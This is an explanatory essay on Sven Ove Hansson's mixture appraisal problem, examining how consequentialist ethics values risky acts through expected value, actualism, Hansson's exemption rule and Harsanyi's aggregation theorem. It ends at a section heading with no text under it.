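# The Mixture Appraisal Problem: How Consequentialist Ethics Values Risk

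## Outcomes, probabilities and the question of how to value a risk

The mixture appraisal problem is the question of how moral theories should apply to acts whose results nobody can know beforehand. Moral theories usually deal with definite results. They imply that one death is better than five, or that killing an innocent person is wrong, but leave open how to judge an act that only might cause a death. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised this question in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) and argued that none of the main theories answers it satisfactorily.

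Philosophers have worked out much of modern ethics using cases without uncertainty. In the most famous, a runaway trolley will certainly kill five people unless somebody turns it, in which case it will certainly kill one. Principles drawn from such cases are hard to extend to cases with uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A person may be quite sure that it is always wrong to kill the innocent, even to save more lives, and have no idea what this implies for an act like driving to work, which has a minuscule chance of killing someone.

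### Outcomes, prospects and expected value

An outcome is one definite way things may turn out after an act. A prospect, or probabilistic mixture, is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. A certain outcome is a prospect with a single member, whose probability is 1.

Consequentialism is the view that the value of outcomes determines how we should judge acts. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures that value by the total welfare of everyone affected, giving each person's welfare equal weight. Neither definition includes probability, so a consequentialist needs a further rule for valuing acts whose outcomes are uncertain. The usual rule is to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For outcomes with values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

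Suppose an act has a 0.01 chance of killing five people and a 0.02 chance of killing one. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07, although no possible outcome has 0.07 deaths. If the two accidents exclude each other, there is a 0.97 chance that nobody dies, and otherwise one or five people die. Another act, with a 0.07 chance of exactly one death and otherwise no deaths, has the same expected number of deaths. Anyone who values prospects by expected deaths alone must therefore treat the two acts as equally bad.

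Expected utility is the same sum taken over utilities, which are numbers that represent a ranking and need not measure welfare directly. The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a medical case that illustrates this. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will bring relief without a complete cure. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure has a utility of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe A because it does best when she weighs the possible outcomes by their probabilities, even though she knows for certain that one of the other drugs would do the patient more good.

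The probabilities in such a sum can be Jill's own degrees of belief or the degrees of belief that her evidence supports, which differ if she reads the evidence badly. Engineers have tended to use objective probabilities instead. In technological risk analysis, as Hansson describes it, a probability is an objective frequency or a physical propensity, and the utility is also tied to an objective quantity, such as a number of deaths.

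For a utilitarian, expected utility is the same as expected value if utility equals welfare. But logic doesn't require utility to equal welfare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a total utilitarian could let utility be any increasing function of total welfare. Suppose the options are 40 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If utility equals welfare, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 50 against 40. If utility equals the square root of welfare, the sure thing is better, with a utility of about 6.3 against 5. Two utilitarians could therefore agree on every comparison between definite outcomes, both accept expected utility, and still disagree about a gamble. Decision theorists usually derive utilities from axioms about consistent choice, so whether those utilities correspond to any moral notion of goodness is a further question.

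### Four things people call a risk

Some of the confusion in this area comes from the word "risk", which has several meanings. It can mean an unwanted event that may or may not occur, as when lung cancer is called a risk that smokers face. It can also mean the cause of such an event, as when smoking is called a major health risk. It can mean the probability of the event, as when someone puts the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life at about 50 percent. When a risk analyst calls the total risk from smoking larger than the risk from some other hazard, the word usually means an expectation value, which is the probability of the unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity, often the number of people killed.

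This last sense of the word is the newest of the four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), it entered risk analysis with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, and has since become the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, where some analysts accept no other. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study. No commercial reactor in the United States had yet had an accident that released significant radioactivity, so his team estimated the dangers by tracing the chains of failures that could melt a reactor core, assigning each chain a probability, and modelling the deaths, illness and property damage that would follow.

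The executive summary explains risk more loosely than the later textbook formula, as an idea that covers both the likelihood and the consequences of an event. It uses car accidents as an example. An American's yearly chance of dying in one was about one in 4,000, which amounted to some 55,000 deaths a year nationwide. The summary suggests that the first number may affect how a person feels about driving, while the second is useful to those who decide on road safety. For the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980, they estimated an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. They also charted how often accidents of each size might happen, which distinguishes rare disasters from the frequent small accidents that a single expected value combines with them.

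Rechard's *Historical Relationship Between Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal and Other Types*, a history of risk assessment from Sandia National Laboratories, traces the use of expectation value to the pricing of annuities and life insurance around 1660. To find the lowest premium that would cover a death benefit, an insurer multiplied the frequency of death at a given age by the sum payable. Expectation value has never been the only measure of risk. Investors often use the variance of returns, or how widely returns scatter around their average. Since 1985, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency has required the whole distribution of possible consequences for radioactive waste disposal.

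Measuring how large a risk is does not settle whether it is right to impose it. Rasmussen's team made no judgment on whether the risks of nuclear power were acceptable and left that to "a broader segment of society". Hansson thinks risk analysts in general have been less careful. He sums up their dominant approach as the rule that imposing a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, measured by their probability-weighted disvalue. This rule uses the expectation value to judge whether imposing a risk is morally acceptable, as well as to describe the risk.

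### The division of labour

The step looks so natural because of how two branches of philosophy divide their work. On the conventional view, ethics assigns values to definite outcomes. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, takes those values as given and combines them with probabilities to determine what to do. On this view, once moral reflection has settled how good outcomes X and Y are, decision theory can determine the value of a fifty-fifty chance of X or Y without any further moral judgment.

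Hansson calls this arrangement "grossly misleading" and so conventional that people seldom state it. He objects to the assumption that probabilities and the values of definite outcomes completely determine the value of a prospect. Some decision theorists do state this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "stochasticism" among the axioms for expected utility theory, under which the permissibility of an option depends only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities. How much this axiom rules out depends on what an outcome can include. The same entry allows an outcome to include the act itself and the identity and motives of the person acting, and on that broad reading the axiom excludes much less than Hansson's wording suggests.

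On a narrow reading it does seem to leave something out. One person might throw a brick from a high building at somebody below, while another throws one without first checking whether anybody is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, it is not obvious that a probability calculus can express the moral difference between these acts. If the first person is a poor shot and the second throws into a busy street, they could have the same chance of hitting somebody. The two prospects would then be identical in terms of injuries and their probabilities, but most people would still think worse of the person who aimed.

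Hansson also questions the conventional practice of treating our judgments of certain outcomes as basic and deriving all others from them. He sees no good reason to think these judgments are always more reliable, since in many areas of life we have more experience of uncertain things than of certain ones. He holds that one set of preferences over definite outcomes may fit several incompatible sets of preferences over prospects. He would rather adjust the two kinds of judgment to each other until the tension between them eases, a process he calls consolidation. This does not show that expected value gives wrong answers, but if Hansson is right, its defenders have to argue for it on moral grounds and cannot present it as neutral arithmetic applied after the ethical questions are settled.

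### Two versions of the problem

Hansson put his question in two forms. In the general form, he takes a moral theory's appraisals of things whose properties are well determined and asks what appraisals the theory, or some generalized form of it, gives of things whose properties are not well determined beforehand. In the probabilistic form, he asks only how the theory appraises probabilistic mixtures of those well-determined things.

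He chose broad terms. A "moral appraisal" can be a judgment that something is good, bad or better than something else, or that it is forbidden, permitted or required. He calls the things appraised "value-carriers", and they include anything that can have moral value, especially human actions and their outcomes. The question therefore makes sense even for a theory that doesn't assign numbers to outcomes.

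The general version covers situations in which nobody has reliable probabilities, which strictly speaking means nearly all situations. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known, which gives "risk" a fifth technical meaning. Outside textbook cases with fair coins and dice, a known probability is a simplification. It is reasonable for a machine part with a long and well-documented record of failures, but much less so for a new type of part, where engineers have only an expert's estimate. The probabilistic version makes a moral theory's task easier by supplying exact probabilities, so a failure there cannot be blamed on missing information.

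In 2004 Hansson called this the causal dilution problem. The name could also cover cases where an act is only one of several causes of an outcome, so he explained in a note that he was concerned only with dilution through uncertainty. He returned to the subject in his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*, where the chapter "Difficulties for Moral Theories" asks whether moral philosophy can deal adequately with risk and uncertainty. Hansson observed there that few people had applied moral theories to risk systematically, so he would have to investigate what the theories could do. The chapter's first section is titled "The mixture appraisal problem", a new name that refers directly to what needs appraising.

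### A question for every theory

Hansson also examines theories other than consequentialism. For theories of rights, he takes up a question from Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 how small a probability of a rights-violating harm still violates the right. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. If the right lapses below some threshold, the theory's defenders have to say where that threshold is, and the theory gives them no basis for choosing one. As Nozick saw, the rights tradition sets no lower limit on certain harms, and counts even the theft of a pin as a violation, so it has no obvious way to set a lower limit on probabilities. Duty-based theories face the same problem when they extend the duty not to harm people into a duty not to endanger them.

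Contract theories, which justify arrangements by the agreement of those who live under them, look more promising because people can agree to risks as well as to certain harms. But if the agreement must be actual, any resident can veto any driver or coal fire, and society cannot function. If it is hypothetical, the parties need a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and the two most prominent writers on the question, John Rawls and John Harsanyi, chose different ones. Rawls had the parties choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. Harsanyi had them maximize expected utility, treating a position that a fifth of the population will occupy as a 20 percent chance of occupying it. Hansson remarks that if the parties agree only because they all use the same rule, the contract adds little to the rule itself.

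Consequentialists seem much better placed. They already rank outcomes, often with numbers, and expected value turns those numbers into a ranking of prospects. But the expected value rule is an addition to the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, utilitarianism in a wide sense is compatible with other ways of valuing uncertain outcomes, such as the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome. Expected value favours the act with 0.07 expected deaths by a wide margin over one that carries a 0.5 chance of one death and no other danger. Maximin favours the second act, because at worst it kills one person, while the first might kill five. People who agree that fewer deaths are better can therefore rank the two acts differently.

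A consequentialist can therefore reject expected value without giving up consequentialism. Hansson nevertheless concluded that utilitarians have no plausible solution to the mixture appraisal problem, mainly because probability-weighted sums of value leave out who bears a risk, who imposes it and whether the people exposed have consented.

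## Hansson's argument that no consequentialist answer works

Hansson reached this conclusion mostly by elimination. He considered two ways a utilitarian might value a prospect, by the outcome that actually follows or by expected utility, and found serious faults in both. He then argued that any other rule based only on probabilities and the values of definite outcomes would leave out the same morally important facts.

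### Judging an act by what actually happens

Actualism, the view that a prospect is worth exactly as much as the outcome that follows, is a natural starting point for a consequentialist. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), Hájek gives the standard statement of objective consequentialism, that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. This statement does not refer to what anybody expected or could have known.

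Hansson tests the view with the case of an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. She leaves it alone, and the transport crosses without damage. An actualist would say she did the right thing, since everything went well and she saved the cost of the work, but most people would say that she gambled and was lucky.

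Hansson's deeper complaint is that if only the actual outcome counts, people will seldom know when they act whether they are acting rightly. We need ethics largely for guidance at that moment, so an actualist will have to provide it some other way. An actualist must also look beyond the actual outcome. The engineer can carry out only one option, so calling it the best means comparing what happened with what would have happened if she had reinforced the bridge. That is easy enough with a bridge, but where the result depends on real chance, there may be no fact about how the other option would have turned out.

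An actualist can answer that "ought" has more than one sense. Jackson's case of Jill and the three drugs, from *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), separates two of them. In the objective sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of drugs B and C is the cure, as a fully informed doctor would. In the evidence-based sense, she ought to prescribe drug A, the safe partial remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decision-making gives two reasons for wanting the evidence-based sense. We would blame Jill for prescribing B or C even if she happened to pick the cure, and "prescribe the cure" is useless advice to someone who cannot tell which drug it is. Likewise, the engineer did nothing wrong in the objective sense, but on her evidence she ought to have reinforced the bridge.

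The two senses have no simple relation to each other. Given her evidence, Jill ought to choose drug A, the only one she knows to be objectively wrong, even though drugs B and C each have an even chance of being objectively right. Muñoz and Spencer start from a case with the same structure in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*. They note that many people still feel that the objective "ought" has more authority whenever we know what it requires, and argue that we have to give up this intuition.

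Distinguishing the two senses makes actualism defensible only as an account of the objective "ought". The mixture appraisal problem still arises for the evidence-based "ought", and actualism doesn't help solve it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry that closely follows Hansson's analysis, also says that even someone who uses actualism to assess past acts needs another theory for decisions about the future. Jackson's case doesn't show that this theory must be expected value, since the maximin rule also selects drug A. The worst result of A is a partial cure, while the worst result of B or C is death.

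It is also doubtful whether expected value gives better practical guidance. Some utilitarians keep actual utility as the criterion of a right act but recommend expected utility as the procedure for choosing one. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, spells out the steps. Jill must list all her options and every possible outcome of each, assign every outcome a value and a probability, multiply each pair, and add up the products. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in many doses and combinations, so she has millions of options. Each has thousands of possible outcomes, if not infinitely many. Finding the act with the best actual outcome is already daunting, and Feldman calls the expected utility calculation "double-daunting".

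Feldman's argument works against anyone who prefers expected utility because it is easier to apply. It does not address the other half of Hansson's objection, that the engineer did something wrong even though the bridge held.

### What expected value rules out

Hansson objects to expected value because it forbids choices that seem morally reasonable, such as taking special care to avoid disasters. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, he compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must prefer the second, even though the first rules out a mass death. Hansson grants that minimising expected deaths is a fairly safe way to minimise actual deaths over many similar decisions, but this doesn't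 help with a decision that people face only once.

It is debatable whether this counts against expected value. People worry more about plane crashes than about car accidents, which are far more likely, and *Risk Ethics* allows that some will see the rule as useful protection against expensive over-caution. The objection also depends on Hansson's condition that deaths count equally and additively. If fifty deaths counted as more than a hundred times as bad as one, the rule would favour the 1 in 1,000 chance of a single death. A utilitarian could get this result by letting utility fall faster with each additional death. The case is therefore an objection to adding up expected deaths, but not to expected utility in its more flexible form.

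The rule also forbids sparing one person a very high risk when doing so raises the expected number of deaths. A chemical factory has a serious gas leak in its machine room, and only one available repairman can fix it. If the managers send him in, he will finish the job but run a 0.9 risk of dying in an explosion immediately afterwards. If they let the gas out instead, he will be in no particular danger, but each of 10,000 people nearby will run a 0.001 risk of dying from the fumes. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 if he doesn't, so the rule requires the managers to send him. Hansson claims that a rational person might refuse, because sending him would be unfair to one individual and infringe his rights, but he does not go as far as saying that it would be wrong.

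He adds that sending the repairman is a fairly safe way to minimise the number of actual deaths. This is true if the neighbours' chances are independent, since the probability that all 10,000 survive the gas is then only about 1 in 22,000. But if they would all live or all die together, depending on the wind, releasing the gas would have a 0.999 chance of killing nobody and a 0.001 chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, so someone who looked only at that number would treat the two situations alike.

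Hansson's encyclopedia entry gives a harder case for expected value than the gas leak. In the gas leak, sparing the repairman adds 9.1 expected deaths, and many people will find that too many to accept for fairness. The entry compares a 0.9 risk of death for one person with a 0.01 risk for each of a hundred people, so the expected deaths are 0.9 and 1. Maximizing expected value still requires exposing the one person to near-certain death, now to avoid only a tenth of an expected death.

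Hansson's remaining objection is that expected value adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total risk to health. The people who live near it bear all of the risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits. The factory would pass a standard risk-benefit analysis, because the analysis compares only the totals. It also doesn't distinguish between facing a serious danger for one's own advantage and exposing someone else to the same danger for that advantage.

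### Which objections are about risk

These objections have different targets, and one way to sort them is to replace the chances with certainties and see whether the complaint still applies. Suppose the factory is certain to give each neighbour a chronic cough. The neighbours can still complain that they are suffering for other people's benefit. This is the familiar objection that utilitarians treat people as mere containers of welfare. *Risk Ethics* acknowledges that this problem belongs to utilitarian theory in general, though risk often makes it worse. It is also a problem for utilitarians more than for consequentialists as such, since a consequentialist can hold that an outcome is better when people share its burdens fairly.

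In the gas leak case, the objection to sacrificing the repairman comes only partly from uncertainty. Some people would still object if either he or ten particular neighbours were certain to die, but each of the ten would then have as much to lose as he does. In Hansson's version, the uncertainty leaves no neighbour with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as the repairman's.

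With the fifty deaths, certainty would remove the disagreement, since everyone agrees that fifty deaths are worse than one. The only dispute is about how much a small chance of a large loss should count, so this objection does concern risk itself. The case of the falling brick involves two different wrongs. Throwing a brick at somebody would be wrong even if it were certain to hit. Throwing one without looking is wrong because the thrower has not checked whether anyone is below, a fault that only someone who is uncertain can commit.

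Hansson accepts that, despite the objections specific to risk, a consequentialist can still look for a better rule than expected value. He therefore needs a more general argument to show that no such rule will work.

### What probabilities and values leave out

Hansson argues that the proposed solutions fail because they all assume that probabilities and the values of definite outcomes are all the information we need. Maximin uses even less information, since it ignores the probabilities. Any rule of this type must value two acts equally if their possible outcomes are equally good and have the same probabilities. If the two brick-throwers are equally likely to hit somebody and their acts still differ morally, such a rule is missing information that no change in how it combines probabilities and values can supply.

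Hansson argues that consequentialist answers leave out the relation between the people involved. Risks, he writes, "are taken, run, or imposed." It matters morally whether someone who hopes to make a fortune risks her own life or somebody else's. A reasonably complete account would have to distinguish intended from unintended exposure, and risks that people take voluntarily from those that others impose on them, with or without their acceptance. It would also have to consider how much the exposed person knew.

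Hansson therefore wants ethics to study the verb "to risk" more than the noun "risk". He thinks this difference partly explains the long dispute over nuclear energy, in which supporters emphasise how small the risks are while opponents question the act of risking a calamity, however improbable. If he is right, estimating the probability of an accident more precisely would not resolve the dispute.

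A consequentialist can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. If one brick-thrower's outcomes include an attempt to hurt somebody and the other's include only carelessness, the outcomes differ, and a rule that uses only probabilities and values can distinguish the two acts. Hansson concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that outcomes can in principle be defined widely enough to include rights violations, intentions and other relevant states of mind. This is a large concession, because those are the features he most often accuses the standard approach of ignoring.

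He argues that the wider descriptions would still leave out the moral implications of risk-taking itself, since these "are not inherent properties of any of the potential outcomes". Suppose the careless thrower's brick lands on an empty pavement. A description of that outcome can include the brick, the pavement and the thrower's indifference. But the throw was dangerous because somebody might have been walking there, and that depends on other possible outcomes.

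Hansson makes this claim in a single sentence, and it depends heavily on the word "inherent". A consequentialist might say that, once the brick has landed, it is still a fact that the thrower exposed passers-by to a risk, and that the description can include this fact like any other. If so, Hansson has found a fault in how utilitarians usually value prospects, but has not shown that every consequentialist theory must share it.

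### When one person may expose another to risk

Hansson instead proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risks of harm, such as damage to health or property, through the actions of others. Such a right holds unless something outweighs it. The question then becomes when other considerations override the right, so that one person may expose another to a risk. Hansson calls this the exemption problem. He specifies that the right persists even when it is overridden, which leaves room for obligations to the people exposed.

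Hansson reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules. The simplest would allow any risk outweighed by its benefits, no matter who gets them, but this would permit the polluting factory. A rule at the other extreme would allow a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person exposed. Since people gain nothing from strangers' driving, this rule would bring back the veto that makes actual consent unworkable, and almost all technology could be vetoed. *Risk Ethics* calls these rules the collectivist and individualist principles, and treats finding a principled compromise between them as perhaps the most important foundational problem in the field.

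Hansson looks for the compromise in exchanges of risk. If everyone may drive, each person accepts a risk from other drivers and can impose a similar risk on them, and all may be better off. But a rule that allowed only exchanges of the same kind of risk would be too narrow. A person may breathe pollution from a nearby factory whose products she never uses, while the people who buy those products breathe pollution from a distant factory that makes something she does use. To allow for such exchanges, Hansson considers permitting any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

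This is still too permissive. It would allow a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work, as long as the workers are at least marginally better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a requirement of justice. Under his final rule, nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the exposure belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". In the later encyclopedia entry, he writes that such a system can be required to eliminate or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability.

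Under Hansson's rule, a defender of a risk has to justify exposing a particular person to it, whom he calls Ms. Smith, rather than just show that the risk is acceptable as an impersonal quantity when weighed against the total benefits. The managers of the Swedish factory would have to show that its neighbours get a fair share of the advantages of the whole system to which the factory belongs. Citing the national economy would not be enough.

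Other writers have used the proposal. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, quotes an earlier version in which the right can be overridden "if" the exposure is part of such a system, and changes "if" to "if and only if". This makes the condition both necessary and sufficient, while Hansson's "unless" makes it only necessary. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* draws on a related method that Hansson developed with Hermansson. The method consists of seven questions about the relations between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. For instance, an assessor asks how far the exposed people benefit, whether they have any say in the risk or access to all the relevant information, and whether compensation could make the distribution less unfair.

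The meaning of "fair" in this method depends on the assessor's moral theory, as does the meaning of "equitable" in Hansson's rule. He called the rule a preliminary proposal that needed further specification. It is also hard to apply to his own example of a gas leak, where the managers must endanger either the repairman or the neighbours. A rule about the fairness of a whole system may imply that the arrangements that led to this choice were unfair without determining whom the managers should endanger.

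The words "to her advantage" raise a further difficulty. A system that lets people drive will bring most of them convenience and kill a few, and nobody knows beforehand who those few will be. To judge whether the system is to Ms. Smith's advantage, someone must weigh a small chance of her death against a large chance of modest benefits, and so must put a value on a prospect. The mixture appraisal problem then returns within a single life, even though nobody's losses are being traded for another person's gains. Hansson remarks in a note that adding up one person's gains and losses also raises problems, but he leaves that issue aside.

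## The case for expected value: long-run totals, axioms and Harsanyi's theorem

The most common defence of expected value is that it gives the best results over many decisions. A less familiar defence from decision theory derives expected utility from general principles about ranking prospects and doesn't depend on repetition. In 1955 Harsanyi extended it to whole societies, and his theorem is the strongest challenge to Hansson's claim that consequentialists have no plausible way to value a risk.

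### Many decisions and single ones

Hansson illustrates the long-run argument with road safety. Suppose a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Because these totals come from many separate accidents, random variation mostly cancels out, and if the estimates are right, about 100 more people a year will actually die without the rule. If the accidents are independent, a year with compulsory belts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being as deadly as a year with optional ones. Anyone who wants fewer road deaths can therefore be almost certain of achieving that by minimising expected deaths.

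Hansson contrasts this with a choice between a 0.001 chance of killing fifty people and a 0.1 chance of killing one. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 for the first option and 0.1 for the second. But nobody can know beforehand whether the first will lead to fewer deaths, and most probably neither would kill anyone. Hansson sees no compelling reason to maximise expected utility in such a case, taken by itself. Repeating the choice strengthens the case for doing so only slowly. Over a hundred such choices, always taking the first option would still carry nearly a one in ten chance of at least one event with fifty deaths, while always taking the second would kill about ten people in all.

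A defender can reply that few decisions stand alone, and Hansson partly agrees. If regulators use expected value for all their decisions on car safety equipment, good and bad luck will largely cancel out across the group, and a larger group can even out the effects of larger accidents. But officials can handle only so many issues together, and how they group them affects what they decide. For example, officials may give the protection of workers against radiation a different priority if they treat it as a radiation issue rather than a workplace issue.

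Some outcomes are also too large to average out over any group of decisions. Nuclear war would be one, even if everyone maximised expected utility in every decision. Hansson's example is the Pentagon, which used secret utilities for an accidental nuclear strike and for a failure to respond to an attack when it designed its command and control systems. The long-run argument therefore works well for decisions about seat belts, but badly for the disasters that people argue about most.

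### From axioms to utilities

A representation theorem applies to single decisions too. It shows that any ranking of prospects that satisfies a few axioms is the same as a ranking by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version in 1944.

Versions differ in their axioms, but they rely mainly on three ideas. One is stochasticism, under which only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter. A 1 in 6 chance of losing a finger is equally bad whether it depends on a die or on a faulty machine. Another is the sure-thing principle, under which an option that is better whether or not some event occurs is also better when we don't know whether it will occur. If one drug is better both for patients with an allergy and for patients without it, a doctor can prescribe that drug without testing for the allergy.

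Continuity means, roughly, that a very slight change in the probabilities never reverses a definite preference. Most people would give up a sure $100 for a near-certain $1,000, even with a tiny chance of getting only $10. But McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, points out that continuity also implies that someone with a very good life should accept some small risk of long enslavement for the chance of a slightly better life. That may be right, but it is a judgment about what is good for people, and writers often present it as a technicality. The axioms also require a complete ranking, in which any two prospects are comparable, and some philosophers doubt that too.

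*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses a person's preferences among fruit to show how the axioms generate utilities. The same steps work for a patient, Ann, whose best possible outcome is a full recovery, with a utility of 1, and whose worst is death, with a utility of 0. To find the utility of a partial recovery, we look for a gamble between these two outcomes that is exactly as good for her. If that gamble is an operation with a 0.8 chance of full recovery and a 0.2 chance of death, a partial recovery has a utility of 0.8. If living in constant pain is exactly as good for her as an operation with a 0.6 chance of full recovery and a 0.4 chance of death, living in constant pain has a utility of 0.6.

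Now suppose a treatment is equally likely to leave Ann with a partial recovery or constant pain. The axioms let us replace each outcome with the equally good operation. The treatment is then as good for her as an operation whose chance of full recovery is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Its utility is therefore 0.7, which is also its expected utility. The averaging follows from replacing outcomes with equally good operations and multiplying probabilities, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

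The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Utilities describe only which gambles are better, so the 0.8 doesn't mean that a partial recovery gives Ann 80 percent of the well-being of a full one. It might give her only half as much and still have a utility of 0.8, if it is bad for her to gamble with her life.

This limits what a consequentialist can get from the axioms. McCarthy argues that a ranking of outcomes and expected utility theory are not enough to rank prospects, contrary to a view he finds in Derek Parfit and Samuel Scheffler. Suppose x is better than y, and y is better than z. If x has a value of 1 and z has 0, then y could have 0.9 or 0.1 without changing the order. An even chance of x or z has an expected value of 0.5, which is worse than y if y has 0.9 and better if y has 0.1. We could find the right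 number for y by comparing it with gambles between x and z, but then we would already be ranking prospects. McCarthy defends expected utility, but on this point he supports Hansson's claim that one ranking of definite outcomes is compatible with several rankings of prospects.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians had long held that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being, but had said little about why it should be a sum. According to Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Bentham never tried to justify adding, and Mill did not even say clearly that he was doing it. Harsanyi derived the sum from premises that don't mention it. He wrote about preferences, but many philosophers now follow John Broome in stating the premises in terms of what is better:

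- Expected utility for each person: the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms.
- Expected utility for society: the ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms.
- Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.
- Impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in which people have which levels of well-being, they are equally good.

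Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short proof of the theorem for two people, which we can work through with numbers. Suppose Ann is joined by a second patient, Bob. A full recovery would be equally good for either of them, and death equally bad. A partial recovery has a utility of 0.8 for Ann but only 0.6 for Bob, because it would leave him worse off than her. On society's scale, the outcome where both recover fully has a utility of 1 and the outcome where both die has a utility of 0. Let x be the utility society should give to the outcome where both recover partially.

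If Ann partly recovers and Bob dies, the outcome is as good for Ann as a 0.8 chance of full recovery and a 0.2 chance of death, and Bob dies either way. By ex ante Pareto, the outcome is therefore as good overall as a 0.8 chance that Ann recovers fully while Bob dies and a 0.2 chance that both die. If w is society's utility for Ann's full recovery and Bob's death, then Ann's partial recovery and Bob's death has a utility of 0.8w. By the same reasoning, Bob's partial recovery and Ann's death has a utility of 0.6v, where v is society's utility for Bob's full recovery and Ann's death.

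Now compare two ways of using a coin. In one, both patients partly recover if it lands heads and both die if it lands tails. In the other, heads means that only Ann partly recovers and tails means that only Bob does, while the other patient dies. Either way, each patient has an even chance of a partial recovery or death. Ex ante Pareto therefore implies that the two prospects are equally good, and because society's ranking follows expected utility:

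0.5x = 0.5 × 0.8w + 0.5 × 0.6v, so x = 0.8w + 0.6v

Repeating the argument with full recoveries gives 1 = w + v, and impartiality makes w and v equal, so each is 0.5. Two partial recoveries then have a utility of 0.7 for society, which is half the sum of 0.8 and 0.6. In general, one prospect is better than another exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities is greater.

### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

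The theorem proves that anyone who accepts these premises must value prospects by a sum of individual utilities, in single decisions as well as repeated ones, but it doesn't prove the premises. It takes the population as fixed, so it doesn't apply to choices that affect how many people will exist. In its usual form it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. McCarthy notes that when people disagree about probabilities, as they do about the risk of reactor accidents, ex ante Pareto can favour a prospect that is certain to turn out worse.

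Applying the theorem also requires knowing how good each prospect is for each person. McCarthy observes that to judge whether a lottery is good for someone, we have to assess each of its possible outcomes for her and then somehow combine those assessments. The same difficulty arose with Ms. Smith and driving. We have to value her prospects by some other means before we can use Harsanyi's theorem to combine them with everyone else's.

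There is also a long dispute about whether the sum has anything to do with utilitarianism. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report, the economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but rejected his interpretation. The theorem adds up utilities, which need not equal the well-being that utilitarians add up. If each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with nothing have about 3.2. The sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both. This is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are.

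To reach utilitarianism, one must also assume that each person's utility rises in proportion to her well-being. Keeping a moderate amount of well-being would then be just as good for someone as a fifty-fifty gamble on doubling it or losing it all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Broome that this is implausible at first sight, though they suggest an indirect defence. Without the assumption of proportionality, Harsanyi's premises support the expected sum of utilities, but not the expected value of total well-being.

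Greaves thinks the dispute is largely "a semantic storm in a teacup". On her account, "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. But however the word is used, the theorem ties society's attitude to inequality to individuals' attitude to risk, since the square-root scale that favours equality between people also favours caution within a life. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, find this link unappealing. They read the theorem more as evidence of a conflict between rationality, ex ante Pareto and equity than as a case for utilitarianism.

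### Tossing a coin for a kidney

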